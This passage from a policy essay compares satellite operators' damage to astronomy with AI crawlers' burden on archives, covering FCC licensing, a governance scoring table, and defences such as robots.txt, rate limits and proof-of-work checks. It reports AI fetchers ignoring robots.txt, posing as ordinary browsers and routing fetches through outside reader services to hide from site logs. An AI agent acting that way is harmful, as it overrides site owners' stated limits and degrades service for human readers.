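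Other authorities do not provide the missing protection. The Federal Aviation Administration considers the environmental effects of rocket launches, but not the satellite's later effects on the sky. The FCC suggested that state and local lighting rules might offer some protection. A town could perhaps use them to refuse the beam, but they would do little to help an observatory in another state or in Chile.

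### A million satellites for AI

SpaceX filed its application for orbital data centres on 30 January 2026, and the FCC (2026) gave the public until 6 March to comment or object. On 25 November the FCC approved up to a million of the satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind, as Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The approval came with deadlines, and the last column of the table shows the minimum number of satellites SpaceX would have to put into operation per day, on average since the previous deadline, to meet each one.

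| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

These rates leave out replacements, which would come to almost 550 a day for a million satellites with Starlink's lifespan. SpaceX may never come close to these numbers. The FCC sets deadlines to stop companies from holding on to frequencies that others could use, but the deadlines also reward fast launching, the opposite of what astronomers had asked for.

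The American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to deny the application. It also urged the agency to require that, before deployment, SpaceX carry out or pay for a study of the damage to federally funded observatories and its cost to taxpayers. The society stressed that this was not a request for an environmental review, probably because it expected the FCC to reject one. But Smith reports that the FCC considered any effects on astronomy or the environment outside its jurisdiction, and on that view it had no basis for ordering the study.

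The society objects to the satellites' infrared and radio emissions as well as their brightness. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which in space it can shed only as infrared light. A satellite full of computers would therefore glow much more strongly in the infrared than a communications satellite, and no coating can prevent this. Most large optical observatories also observe in the infrared. On infrared light, SpaceX's reply to objectors offered only to help establish guidelines. SpaceX also said it would make limited use of its radio downlink, but the society noted that it gave no figures for how often, or for how many satellites would transmit at once.

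The radio arrangements show how weak the FCC's authority over such a system could become. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that the satellites will communicate mainly by laser, and that the FCC allows them to use radio only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX must coordinate with other users of those frequencies and stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. The FCC also put off deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere, so it was willing to withhold approval on debris, which it considers its responsibility. But its authority over the million satellites depends on their use of backup radio, and an operator that did without radio might not need an FCC licence at all.

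In 2022 the FCC attached a condition on optical astronomy to its approval of 7,500 SpaceX satellites. In 2026, under the same statute, it told astronomers that the effects of a million SpaceX satellites were outside its jurisdiction. It also approved the million all at once instead of in instalments, so SpaceX does not have to return for permission to build the second half. This seems to me the more serious loss for astronomers, because future approvals were the main thing SpaceX still needed from the FCC.

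The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider astronomy for as long as no other licensing agency can. The European Southern Observatory had sent the FCC its simulations of the damage. In BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Impact astronomy, pollute the atmosphere, risk major collisions* (2026), the observatory acknowledges that companies are making individual satellites dimmer, but says the approved number of satellites would leave more streaks than astronomers can mitigate. Its director general, Andreas Kaufer, called for international mechanisms to assess projects whose effects cross national borders. Foreign observatories can file comments with the FCC but have no representation in Congress, which sets the FCC's powers.

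Starmind is an AI deployment. *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) describes satellites that would process AI workloads in orbit and send the results back to Earth, and SpaceX told the FCC that it wants to meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity". AI companies usually damage shared knowledge resources through the text they collect or produce, but here the harm would come from the hardware, and people using an AI service would have no way of knowing that their requests had added to it. Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, compiled by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group. Five are American and will need FCC approval for their radio links.

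### Other routes to a limit

**NOAA certification.** The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and oceans agency, includes the Office of Space Commerce. In July 2026 NOAA was proposing a voluntary process to certify new kinds of space activity that no other agency regulates, including Reflect Orbital's mirrors. Zhang reports that the office's head, Taylor Jordan, told a House hearing that the office intended to consider effects on astronomy and light pollution.

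A voluntary certificate could still give astronomers some leverage if companies wanted one badly enough. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising their companies' activities in space, and a certificate would let a mirror company show investors and foreign governments that the United States had met this duty. SpaceX would have less reason to apply for a certificate for Starmind, since it already has the licence it needs to start. If NOAA judged a project harmful, the company could withdraw its application and launch anyway, unless Congress made certification compulsory.

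Congress has not passed the Dark and Quiet Skies Act. As introduced in the Senate, the bill would set up a centre under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to develop and promote ways of reducing satellite interference. Astronomers would gain public money and an official body for work that volunteers now do. The bill would not let any agency refuse a licence because a satellite is too bright, so it would not by itself close the gap that the FCC identified. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

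Congress could close the gap more directly with a short amendment requiring the FCC to consider optical astronomy when it licenses satellites. That would remove the FCC's legal objection. It would also put an agency of radio engineers and lawyers in charge of judging reflected light, although the FCC could ask the NSF to do the technical work, as it did in 2022.

The European Commission proposed the **EU Space Act** in June 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states have to agree on it before it takes effect. The proposal covers light and radio pollution and would apply from 2030. It has the strongest leverage of the four routes because it would bind foreign operators that provide space services in the EU as well as European ones. SpaceX could lose its many European Starlink customers if it ignored the rules.

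The leverage over Starmind is less certain. A European might use an AI service on the ground without knowing that some of the computing took place in orbit, and SpaceX might sell that computing only to an American AI company. Whether this counts as providing a space service in the EU would depend on the final text. The negotiators could settle the question now, before any such business exists and can lobby against them.

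**The United Nations.** The UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space will discuss the effects of satellites on astronomy every year through 2029. Zhang writes that this could one day lead to some form of international agreement. Of the four routes, only this one could bind both Chinese and American operators, which matters because China's Guowang satellites are already much brighter than Starlink's. But the committee works by consensus, so any member can block a text, including the governments whose companies launch the most satellites. Voluntary guidelines are therefore more likely than a treaty.

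Until then, American decisions will have influence well beyond the United States. Randolph points out that foreign companies need the FCC's permission to serve American customers, and that other countries tend to follow its lead on commercial satellites. A brightness condition from the FCC would therefore have affected some foreign constellations too.

The UN talks are due to end four years before SpaceX must have its first Starmind satellite in operation, though the company can launch sooner. Later rules could still affect much of the fleet because operators have to keep replacing their satellites. The FCC's licence runs for 15 years from the first satellite's certification and probably covers replacements, so a new American law would have to apply to existing licences to cover those satellites. A European rule on market access would apply to whatever satellites SpaceX was flying when it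 sold the service in Europe.

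## Why some satellite remedies worked and others failed

Astronomers got very different results from four attempts to restrain satellite operators, although the FCC licensed the operators in all four. SpaceX now steers its radio beams away from American telescopes and has made its satellites fainter, though not faint enough. AST's BlueBirds are still far too bright, and the FCC approved Reflect Orbital's mirror without any of the requirements astronomers had asked for. Seven conditions explain most of the difference, and readers can check for them in any private use of a shared knowledge resource.

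### The seven conditions

1. The operators are few and identifiable. Keepers can negotiate with a dozen companies but not with thousands of strangers. Large constellations need radio frequencies, so their plans appear in public filings with the ITU and national regulators. *A Report to ESO Council on the Impact of Satellite Constellations* (2021) used these filings to estimate how many satellites companies were planning.
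2. Outsiders can measure the harm and trace it. If keepers have to rely on an operator's own figures, they can't catch a broken promise. If they can measure only the total, they can't tell which operator should change. Anyone with a suitable camera can record a satellite and match its track to public orbit data.
3. A cheap fix exists. What counts as cheap depends on what the operator sells. SpaceX accepted hotter components to make its satellites fainter, but it dropped the visor once it got in the way of lasers. The fix also has to arrive before launch, as the long dispute over Iridium's interference showed.
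4. The keepers speak with one voice. An operator that hears conflicting demands can choose the easiest one, or wait until its critics agree. Astronomers settled on magnitude 7 within about a year, so every company heard the same number.
5. Someone holds a lever and will use it. The FCC can refuse a licence, but this is no help to astronomers if it believes the law forbids it to consider reflected light. Levers also run out, because an operator that has its last approval has nothing left to ask for.
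6. The operator itself depends on the resource. It then bears some of the cost of the damage and has a reason to stop even when nobody is checking.
7. The rules cover totals and future products. Otherwise an operator can keep every promise about its present model while it launches more of them, or a bigger one. This gap is not peculiar to astronomy. The FCC accepts responsibility for space debris, but its rules do not consider the combined collision risk of a whole constellation. It asked for comments on the question in 2020 and has adopted no rule since.

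### Scoring the four cases

In the table, 2 means a case meets the condition, 1 means it partly does, and 0 means it does not. The radio column covers SpaceX's arrangements with American observatories.

| Condition | Radio coordination | Starlink dimming | BlueBird | Reflect Orbital mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, identifiable operators | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harm that outsiders can measure and trace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
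| Cheap fix | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keepers with one voice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Usable lever | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator depends on the resource | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules for totals and future products | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 14 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

**Radio coordination** scores well because astronomers had a treaty right to some bands, a numerical threshold and a regulator that required SpaceX to coordinate. Most of the fix is also in software, since Starlink satellites can already steer their beams. SpaceX partly depends on the resource, because it needs quiet frequencies too and the same treaty protects its links. Radio coordination loses a point on totals because no procedure divides the 5 percent limit on spoiled data among operators, and the rules barely cover accidental radiation from electronics. Judging by these scores, the arrangement will probably last and spread to other operators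 that need American licences, but background noise will probably get worse as fleets grow.

**Starlink dimming** was cheap but incomplete. SpaceX would have to dim its Mini satellites by a further 44 to 62 percent, depending on their altitude, to meet the limit. The FCC made SpaceX negotiate with the NSF and approved its satellites in instalments, which gave astronomers some leverage until 2026. No rule limits the number of satellites or the brightness of the next model. In October 2026 the FCC approved 15,000 more for direct service to phones, according to SatNews, although SpaceX's present phone satellites are about five times as bright as the limit. These scores predict that designs will improve but stop short of the limit, and that larger and more numerous satellites will cancel some of the gain. They also predict that SpaceX will make less effort from now on, since it already has permission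 for a million data centres.

AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird satellites are about 30 times as bright as the limit, so the company would have to cut their brightness by 97 percent to meet it. Each antenna array measures 223 square metres, according to de Selding's *FCC OKs 248-satellite AST SpaceMobile D2D constellation*. AST can tilt the arrays, but it can't shrink them much without losing the connection to ordinary phones.

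Licensing also put little pressure on operators, because the FCC gave them credit for helping optical astronomers but would not refuse a licence over harm to optical astronomy. ISS Tracker's *FCC clears AST SpaceMobile constellation as launch setback clouds ramp-up* reports that the FCC's 2024 order required AST only to make a good-faith effort to reduce its satellites' brightness. The FCC licensed five satellites at first, then 20 more, and the remaining 223 in April 2026. By then NASA had warned the FCC that the projected light pollution exceeded the thresholds astronomers recommend. In its *Authorization and Order* (2026), the FCC cited AST's preliminary agreement with the NSF and its regular meetings with NASA, and counted the company's efforts on optical astronomy as a reason to approve the rest. Eleven weeks later, the same bureau chief ruled that the mirror's effects on optical astronomy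 were no basis for refusing a licence.

AST will probably keep tilting its satellites and attending meetings while the satellites remain far brighter than the limit. This will be easy to check, because AST must have half of its 248 satellites operating by August 2030.

**The Reflect Orbital mirror** has no fix, because the company is selling the reflected light. *Who Owns the Night Sky* (2026) describes the company's plan to deliver up to 36,000 lux, or full daylight, by 2035. As the American Astronomical Society (2026) told the FCC, this satellite is designed to reflect light, while others do so incidentally. The case scores only 1 for measurement because astronomers had to argue from simulations before the launch, which let the FCC dismiss some of the harms as hypothetical.

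Astronomers also asked for different things. The American Astronomical Society wanted the FCC to deny the application, the International Astronomical Union wanted conditions, and Britain's Royal Astronomical Society argued that even the test should not go ahead. This probably made no difference to the outcome, since the FCC's view of its powers ruled out all three requests. No rule covers how large a constellation can be either. Reflect Orbital said in its *Consolidated Opposition and Reply* (2026) that the test would inform "the limits (if any)" on the size of a future constellation, which leaves the decision to the company.

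Reflect Orbital will probably keep its beam off major observatories, because that costs it little, but it has no reason to accept a cap on the brightness or number of its satellites. The voluntary certificate that the Office of Space Commerce has proposed for new space activities is unlikely to give it one. The Space Review's *Getting to yes—or no* explains that other agencies would have 30 days to object, and that an application would pass automatically if the office did not act within 120 days.

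The table fits these four cases partly because its conditions come from them, so other cases are a better test. Amazon's Leo satellites resemble Starlink on every condition, and they exceed the limit by almost the same factor as the Mini at 550 km. Iridium fits less well. It would score about 9, more than Starlink dimming, yet it missed its deadline by many years because it had no complete fix for satellites already in orbit and no government would switch the service off. The total score is therefore misleading, because the fix and the lever matter more than the other conditions, and good scores on those don't make up for lacking both.

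### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom, who disputed Hardin's account of the commons, looked for specific rules that long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems had in common. She didn't find any. They did share broader features, which Ostrom, in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, calls design principles. There are eight:

- clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it;
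- rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute;
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect;
- monitors who answer to the users;
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences;
- cheap ways to settle disputes;
- outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise;
- for large systems, several layers of organisation, from local to overall.

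Satellite constellations are well monitored because volunteers around the world publish measurements of each one. Radio astronomy is also governed at several levels, with observatories, national regulators and the ITU each doing part of the work.

Most of the other principles fit badly. The boundary principle in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* covers who is entitled to harvest the resource, and nobody keeps a list of such people for the sky. Astronomers can comment on the rules for satellites but have no vote on them. Penalties do not start small, either. Germany's regulator threatened to revoke Iridium's whole licence, a penalty too drastic for any government to carry out.

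Ostrom's work is hard to apply to astronomers and satellite operators mainly because she studied people who could all damage the same resource. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, users themselves create the institutions that succeed. A fisher who takes less can expect the neighbours to take less in return, but astronomers can't offer SpaceX similar restraint in exchange for its own. Radio is closer to Ostrom's cases because satellite operators also suffer from interference.

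### Coase on bargaining

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbouring farmer's crops. Suppose that adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher will add the steer only if it earns more than $3. If the law doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the steer away, so the rancher will again add it only if it earns more than that. The law therefore determines who pays, but not whether the rancher adds the steer.

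This result holds only if bargaining is free, and Coase emphasised that it usually isn't. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. When these transaction costs exceed the gain from a deal, the harm continues unless the law has already given the right to the party who values it most.

Coase came to this argument through his work on the FCC. In an article published a year earlier, he had proposed selling rights to radio frequencies. The Fraser Institute's *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) includes a chapter on spectrum.

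Coase's theory explains the gap between radio and optical astronomy better than Ostrom's principles do. SpaceX and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory could reach a deal easily because there was one main party on each side, the treaty had already defined some of the rights, and the observatory could check compliance from logs. Optical astronomers have no such right, so under Coase's theory they would have to pay satellite operators to keep the sky dark. There are thousands of observatories and amateurs, and all of them would benefit if any one paid, so each would do better to wait for the others.

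The theory does not easily explain why SpaceX gave up electrical power to make its satellites fainter when astronomers had not paid it and had no enforceable right to make it do so. Paying operators would also create problems, since a company could propose very bright satellites just to be paid for dimming them.

### Self-regulation under the threat of law

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied why European industries sometimes regulate themselves. Governments rely on companies in technically complex fields because companies have the expertise. But a company has little reason to restrain itself unless it believes the government will otherwise impose something worse. The "hierarchy" in the title is the state's power to command, and its "shadow" is that power's influence when the state is not using it.

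This theory best explains why SpaceX kept dimming its satellites while it had applications before the FCC. The threat came from a regulator that could delay or refuse approval rather than from a legislature, but it worked in the same way. The theory also predicts that SpaceX will miss its target of magnitude 7 for its data centres, because the target is voluntary and the threat behind it has nearly gone. If the company reaches the target anyway, publicity or engineering habit must matter more than the theory implies.

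A credible threat of regulation helps, but it isn't enough. AST faced the same regulator as SpaceX but dimmed its BlueBird satellites far less. A threat can make a company adopt a fix, but not one that its product rules out. Meyer found that self-regulation also failed in European intermodal transport, which moves freight in one container by several means, such as road and rail. It failed even though the European Commission's threat to legislate was credible and the authorities had considerable control over the industry's process.

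### Is the comparison with AI fair?

One good reason to doubt that satellites can teach keepers of archives and journals very much is that the sky recovers. Starlink satellites last about five years, so if companies stopped launching, the lower orbits would mostly clear within a decade or so. But withdrawing a false paper does not remove the citations and copies already made of it. Waiting for proof of harm is therefore riskier with text than with satellites. This difference doesn't apply to every kind of damage, though. An overloaded server recovers as soon as the crawler stops, while an astronomer who loses an image of a brief event can't take it again.

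AI companies also need good data, whereas satellite companies don't need dark skies. On the condition about dependence, AI companies would score 1 or even 2 where Starlink dimming scores 0. But a company that holds back gets less data than its rivals, while the benefit of its restraint is spread among all of them. A company that has already copied an archive also needs it less, except for new material. Dependence therefore gives AI companies an incentive to protect these resources, but it will probably do little until they act together or someone makes them pay.

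Another objection is that AI helps the scholars it burdens. Researchers use language models to search the literature, write code and correct their English, while a passing Starlink satellite does nothing for a telescope. The people who maintain shared knowledge resources will therefore disagree about how much to restrict AI, and the same scientist may draft a paper with a model and, as a reviewer, complain about machine-written submissions. This makes it harder to agree on joint demands. Blanket bans would also take away useful tools, so rules for AI have to target harmful uses.

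It is also harder to identify who is responsible with AI than with satellites. Almost anyone can run a crawler under a false name or submit a machine-written paper, whereas ten thousand satellites can't be launched in secret.

The case for comparing satellites with AI rests on who bears the harm. In both fields it spreads thinly over people who never agreed to it, while a few operators take most of the gain. *All People, One Sky* (2023) summarises a consultation with communities affected by satellites. Nearly everyone consulted had noticed many more satellites in the previous two years and was worried. A common theme was that the sky belongs to everyone, though the paper notes that this was one sample and other communities may think differently. Readers who come across a false article, or volunteers who spend an evening removing one, are in much the same position. Each loses too little to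 justify going to court or attending a hearing, so the harm continues unless the resource's keeper acts for all of them.

The comparison between satellites and AI therefore seems fair for raising questions, but it doesn't justify copying the remedies. The objections to it change the answers on several conditions, sometimes for the better. For example, unlike an observatory, a website can refuse to serve an AI operator if it can recognise the crawler.

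## Protecting open archives and websites from AI crawlers

To block AI crawlers, a website has to distinguish them from the readers, search engines and archives it wants to admit. People who run archives and websites have tried many defences since 2024, and crawler operators have got around most of them.

### How much traffic crawlers cause

The first broad evidence came from two surveys in April 2025. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), whose members run free online collections of research, received 66 responses to its survey. Shearer and Walk (2025) report in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* that 44 of them came from Europe, Canada and the United States. More than 90 percent of the repositories were encountering aggressive bots, often more than once a week, and Knowledgespeak reports that many had suffered disruptions.

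The GLAM-E Lab, which works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums, received survey responses from 43 institutions. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* reports that 39 had noticed rising traffic, and that 27 of those blamed bots at least in part. Weinberg warns that working out where traffic comes from is "more art than science", and that institutions with bot trouble were more likely to answer, a bias COAR's figure may share. The surveys show that the problem was common, but not what share of all archives had it.

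Averages hide much of the damage because crawlers tend to arrive in swarms. One collection in Weinberg's study normally had about 500 visits a day, but about 10,000 on one day each month. Another institution's server went from under 25 percent load to 100 percent within twenty minutes. Staff restarted it, but the load immediately returned to 100 percent and stayed there until the swarm moved on. Many institutions did not anticipate these surges because popular tools for counting visitors exclude bots by default.

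Crawlers cost Wikimedia more to serve than people do. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that regional data centres keep copies of recently read pages, while requests for rarely read pages have to travel to a core data centre, which costs more. People mostly read the same popular pages, but crawlers go through everything. Bots therefore made about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to need the expensive route.

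The extra load also leaves less capacity for surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people played a video of a 1980 presidential debate that some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Bots had already raised the everyday traffic on those connections.

Newer figures are worse, but they come from individual sites. In August 2026, Ryabitsev counted about six million requests a day for individual code changes on the Linux servers, and estimated that only about 2 percent of the servers' total traffic was legitimate. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that the owner of a database of charity donors counted 214 page loads by bots for every one by a person that same month. Libraries were still struggling that autumn. Stroshane's *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (2026) passes on reports to the American Library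 Association of bots flooding catalogues with spam searches, and Maimann's *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (2026) describes academic sites slowing down or crashing.

Part of the growth comes from a newer kind of crawler, usually called a fetcher, which downloads a page when somebody asks an AI assistant a question. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, showing that such fetches grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. A company might one day have enough training text, but fetches will keep growing as long as people ask assistants more questions.

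### Forty crawlers that follow the rules

Duke University Libraries ask crawlers to wait at least ten seconds between requests. If 40 crawlers each waited exactly ten seconds, together they would make four requests a second, or 345,600 a day. People normally make about one request a second on Duke's catalogue of books and media, so the crawlers would bring about four times as much traffic as all the human users.

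The catalogue stopped working at more than 40 requests a second, so it would probably survive these 40 crawlers but not 400. As with satellites, a limit on each crawler does not limit the total. Forty crawlers is a realistic number. A study of 36 websites at Duke in early 2025 found 130 bots that gave their names, and many more that did not. One company can also account for several crawlers. Petrillo and Müller explain in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that different teams at a large company may each take the same data without knowing about the others.

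Request counts can also mislead, because some requests take far more computing time than others. In October 2025 a swarm of bots hit the University of Maryland's digital collections for about three days. *Attack of the Bots! AI Harvesters and Libraries* (Dohe, 2025) lists just under 4,000 unique visitors, about 87 percent of them from Asia. Many searched a specialised collection of musical scores, each time with a different combination of filters, such as pieces for six trombones and an alto saxophone. The server had to process each combination from scratch, and real users faced delays and timeouts. A sensible total limit for such a site would count computing time as well as requests.

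### robots.txt

A robots.txt file can ask named crawlers to stay out of certain pages and to wait between requests. The crawler's owner decides whether to comply.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether bots obeyed robots.txt on one busy site at Duke. They used three versions of the file for two weeks each. The first asked for a 30-second delay between requests, the second allowed most bots into only one section of the site, and the third banned most bots altogether. The table shows the percentage of each bot's behaviour that complied.

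| Bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63 | 31 | 100 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetcher) | 91 | 13 | 100 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93 | 90 | 20 |
| Applebot (Apple, search) | 84 | 44 | 4 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| Headless Chrome (a browser that software operates) | 4 | 28 | 1 |
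| Average of all bot types | 62 | 31 | 26 |

On average, bots seem to comply less as the rules become stricter, but the figures for the delay rule overstate compliance. A bot that visited only once counted as compliant, and many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the rule existed. The training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic always obeyed the full ban. Some of the low scores may come from other bots using a well-known crawler's name. Kim and colleagues also found that fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread robots.txt within a week, so a new ban may take a long time to work.

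The fetchers have since become harder to control. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues put pages with unique hidden codes on their own servers and asked AI services about them, using the codes to match each answer to the request behind it. Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before nearly all its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested the file, although it had obeyed the full ban at Duke a year and a half earlier. OpenAI argues that robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a person starts each fetch. The fetcher of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented itself as an ordinary browser, and the team could not attribute any request for robots.txt to it.

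The test servers' robots.txt did not ban any bots, so this experiment shows which bots read the file but not whether Anthropic's fetcher would obey a ban. However, a fetcher that never reads the file could comply with a ban only by chance.

Agents can also get a page's content without visiting the site themselves. *ScrapeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents follow the rules when a user tells them to scrape a site, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fetched content through outside reader services for 409 of 1,895 websites. The website's logs would then show the reader service and not the agent.

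In late 2026, robots.txt is still worth having because it takes almost no effort and, according to the best evidence, some large companies' training crawlers obey it. It does little against several of the fetchers and nothing against crawlers whose owners hide them.

### Rate limits and bulk downloads

A rate limit caps how fast any one visitor can download, so it works only if the site can tell visitors apart, usually by their internet addresses. The swarms crawling the Linux servers avoid the limit by making four or five requests from each address and never using it again. At five requests per address, six million requests a day would need 1.2 million addresses, each with too little traffic to stand out.

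An overloaded server can also return a Retry-After message specifying how long to wait before trying again. None of the services that Chen and colleagues tested waited. When a page redirected visitors in an endless loop, OpenAI's fetcher stopped after one redirect, while xAI's followed between 57 and 77.

Wikimedia has tried to discourage anonymous requests to its APIs. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) reproduces its March announcement that about a third of API requests came from unidentified sources. Wikimedia planned low limits for anonymous requests, higher limits for users who identified themselves, and exemptions for the bots that volunteers use to maintain Wikipedia. This seems better than trying to detect bad crawlers, since Wikimedia only has to recognise the users it wants to help.

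Limits on crawlers are easier to justify if the site also offers a more efficient way to get the data. Wikimedia has long provided bulk copies of Wikipedia's text. But a member of The Signpost's team, commenting on the post by Mueller and colleagues, pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk copy of its images and other media for more than a decade, although demand for those files caused most of the growth in traffic.

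The same comment quotes a limit of 25 megabits a second for media downloads. At that speed a crawler can collect 270 gigabytes a day. Copying all 144 million files would take almost 18 months if they averaged one megabyte, which is probably too low for a collection that includes video. This delay is a real drawback for an archive whose principles include everyone's right to make a complete copy.

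Mueller replied that bulk copies would help researchers and developers but not necessarily stop companies, which prefer one tool that works on every site. The crawlers on the Linux servers ignore the bulk download offered there, which supports this view. Bulk downloads are therefore an easy fix, but they only work when crawler operators look for them.

### Proof-of-work checks

A proof-of-work check makes each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before the page loads. The Linux servers and Duke use a program called Anubis. The visitor's browser must find a piece of text that, combined with the visitor's address and a secret from the site, produces a hash (a scrambled number) beginning with a set number of zeros. The browser can find this text only by repeated guessing, but the server can check it with a single calculation.

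A hash normally consists of hexadecimal digits, which have 16 possible values, so requiring one more zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder. Four zeros take about 65,500 guesses on average, and five take about a million. Ryabitsev began with four, and the crawlers stayed away for a few months. When they came back and began solving the puzzle, the site moved to five. Phones then needed several seconds to solve it and became uncomfortably warm, and a few months later the crawlers could solve it too. The check still stops about 66 percent of the six million daily requests, but 33 percent now get through.

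Ryabitsev remarks that the operators must be using a great deal of computing to solve the puzzles, but the amount may be smaller than it looks. If each of the two million successful requests a day needed a million guesses, the total would be about two trillion guesses. One good graphics card can make billions of guesses a second and would finish in minutes. The operators may be using slower machines, but a puzzle that an old phone can solve will always take little of a data centre's computing power.

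Duke's sites became much faster after it introduced the check in June 2025. The check also blocks some people, especially those with older browsers or with cookies or JavaScript turned off. They can write to the library, which usually answers within five business days.

### Blocking addresses and networks

Ryabitsev describes how administrators and crawlers kept adapting to each other. At first the crawlers identified themselves by name, so administrators blocked those names. When the crawlers began imitating ordinary browsers, administrators blocked individual IP addresses. When the requests spread across whole ranges of addresses at cloud computing companies, administrators blocked the companies' networks.

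Finally, the requests began to arrive from millions of home and mobile connections. Some makers of apps, including smart-TV apps, earn money by adding software that lets other companies send traffic through their users' internet connections. A site that blocks the address of one of these connections also blocks people who have probably never heard of the crawler.

xAI's requests also came from more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of them at random, and only 38 came from hosting companies, so blocking data centres would have missed most of them.

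A network provider such as Cloudflare can detect crawlers better than a single library can, because it sees traffic to many sites. Five requests to one archive look harmless, but the provider can notice a visitor that makes five requests to each of a thousand archives. Providers can also show suspicious visitors a test meant to be easy for people. PatronView's owner reports that only 0.24 percent of visitors solved it and concludes that bots do not try, although people who gave up would also be counted as not solving it.

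Blocking by country is the crudest option. It would have stopped most of the Maryland swarm, but it would also have blocked every genuine reader in those countries.

### Paid access

Wikimedia's licences let anyone reuse its articles for free, so Wikimedia Enterprise sells reliable, high-volume delivery rather than the content itself. *Mining the commons* argues that small donors had unwittingly subsidised commercial AI training, and that the Wikimedia Foundation pursued licensing deals only after the costs became unsustainable. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, publicly urged Google, OpenAI and others to stop scraping and pay for the service.

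A company that can scrape for free has little reason to pay, so charging for access depends on effective limits on scraping. Wikimedia's new limits probably do as much for its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, as any appeal to fairness does. Most archives are in a much weaker position, because a company that finds one too expensive can do without it.

Cloudflare introduced a more general scheme, pay-per-crawl, in 2025. A participating site returns a "payment required" response with a price, and the crawler's operator pays or goes without the page. The scheme can work only for crawlers that identify themselves. Another flaw is that the publisher receives one payment for each fetch, however many answers rely on the page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use a page fetched for one user to answer others' questions, sometimes for a day or more.

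Really Simple Licensing, a proposed extension of robots.txt, would let a site charge per answer instead. Amell (2025) quotes an archive manager who observed that AI companies had been quiet about the proposal. The site would also have to trust the AI company's count of answers, because the site can record only the fetch.

Payment at least addresses diversion, which none of the technical defences do. Cloudflare's figures show that Anthropic's crawlers make about 3,000 fetches for every visitor they send to a site. PatronView's owner measured 35,000. Websites used to let search engines copy their pages in return for readers, but crawlers with these ratios send hardly any.

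### Preference signals and signed requests

Many keepers want to allow search but not AI training, which a standard robots.txt file cannot express. In early 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains technical standards for the internet, set up a working group to agree on a vocabulary for such preferences and a way to attach them to robots.txt or to individual pages. The group missed its first target of August 2025. One difficulty is deciding whether an AI answer that draws on a page counts as search.

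Cloudflare went ahead with its own version, Content Signals. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes it as a line in robots.txt with separate preferences for search, AI input (using a page in an answer) and AI training. Cloudflare announced that it would add the line to the files it manages for its customers, so one company's defaults may spread faster than an agreed standard. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues found that there was still no rule covering everything an AI search agent does. A finished standard would be as voluntary as robots.txt, but crawler operators would find it harder to claim that they had misunderstood a site owner's wishes.

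Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for crawlers to prove their identity. An operator would sign each request with a secret key, and the website would check the signature against the operator's published key. An impostor using the crawler's name could not forge its signature. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) cites the group's draft of September 2026, so the standard was not yet final. Signatures cannot identify a crawler that does not sign, but they would give crawlers such as the Internet Archive's a reliable way past a site's defences.

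### The copyright commitments in the EU's code of practice

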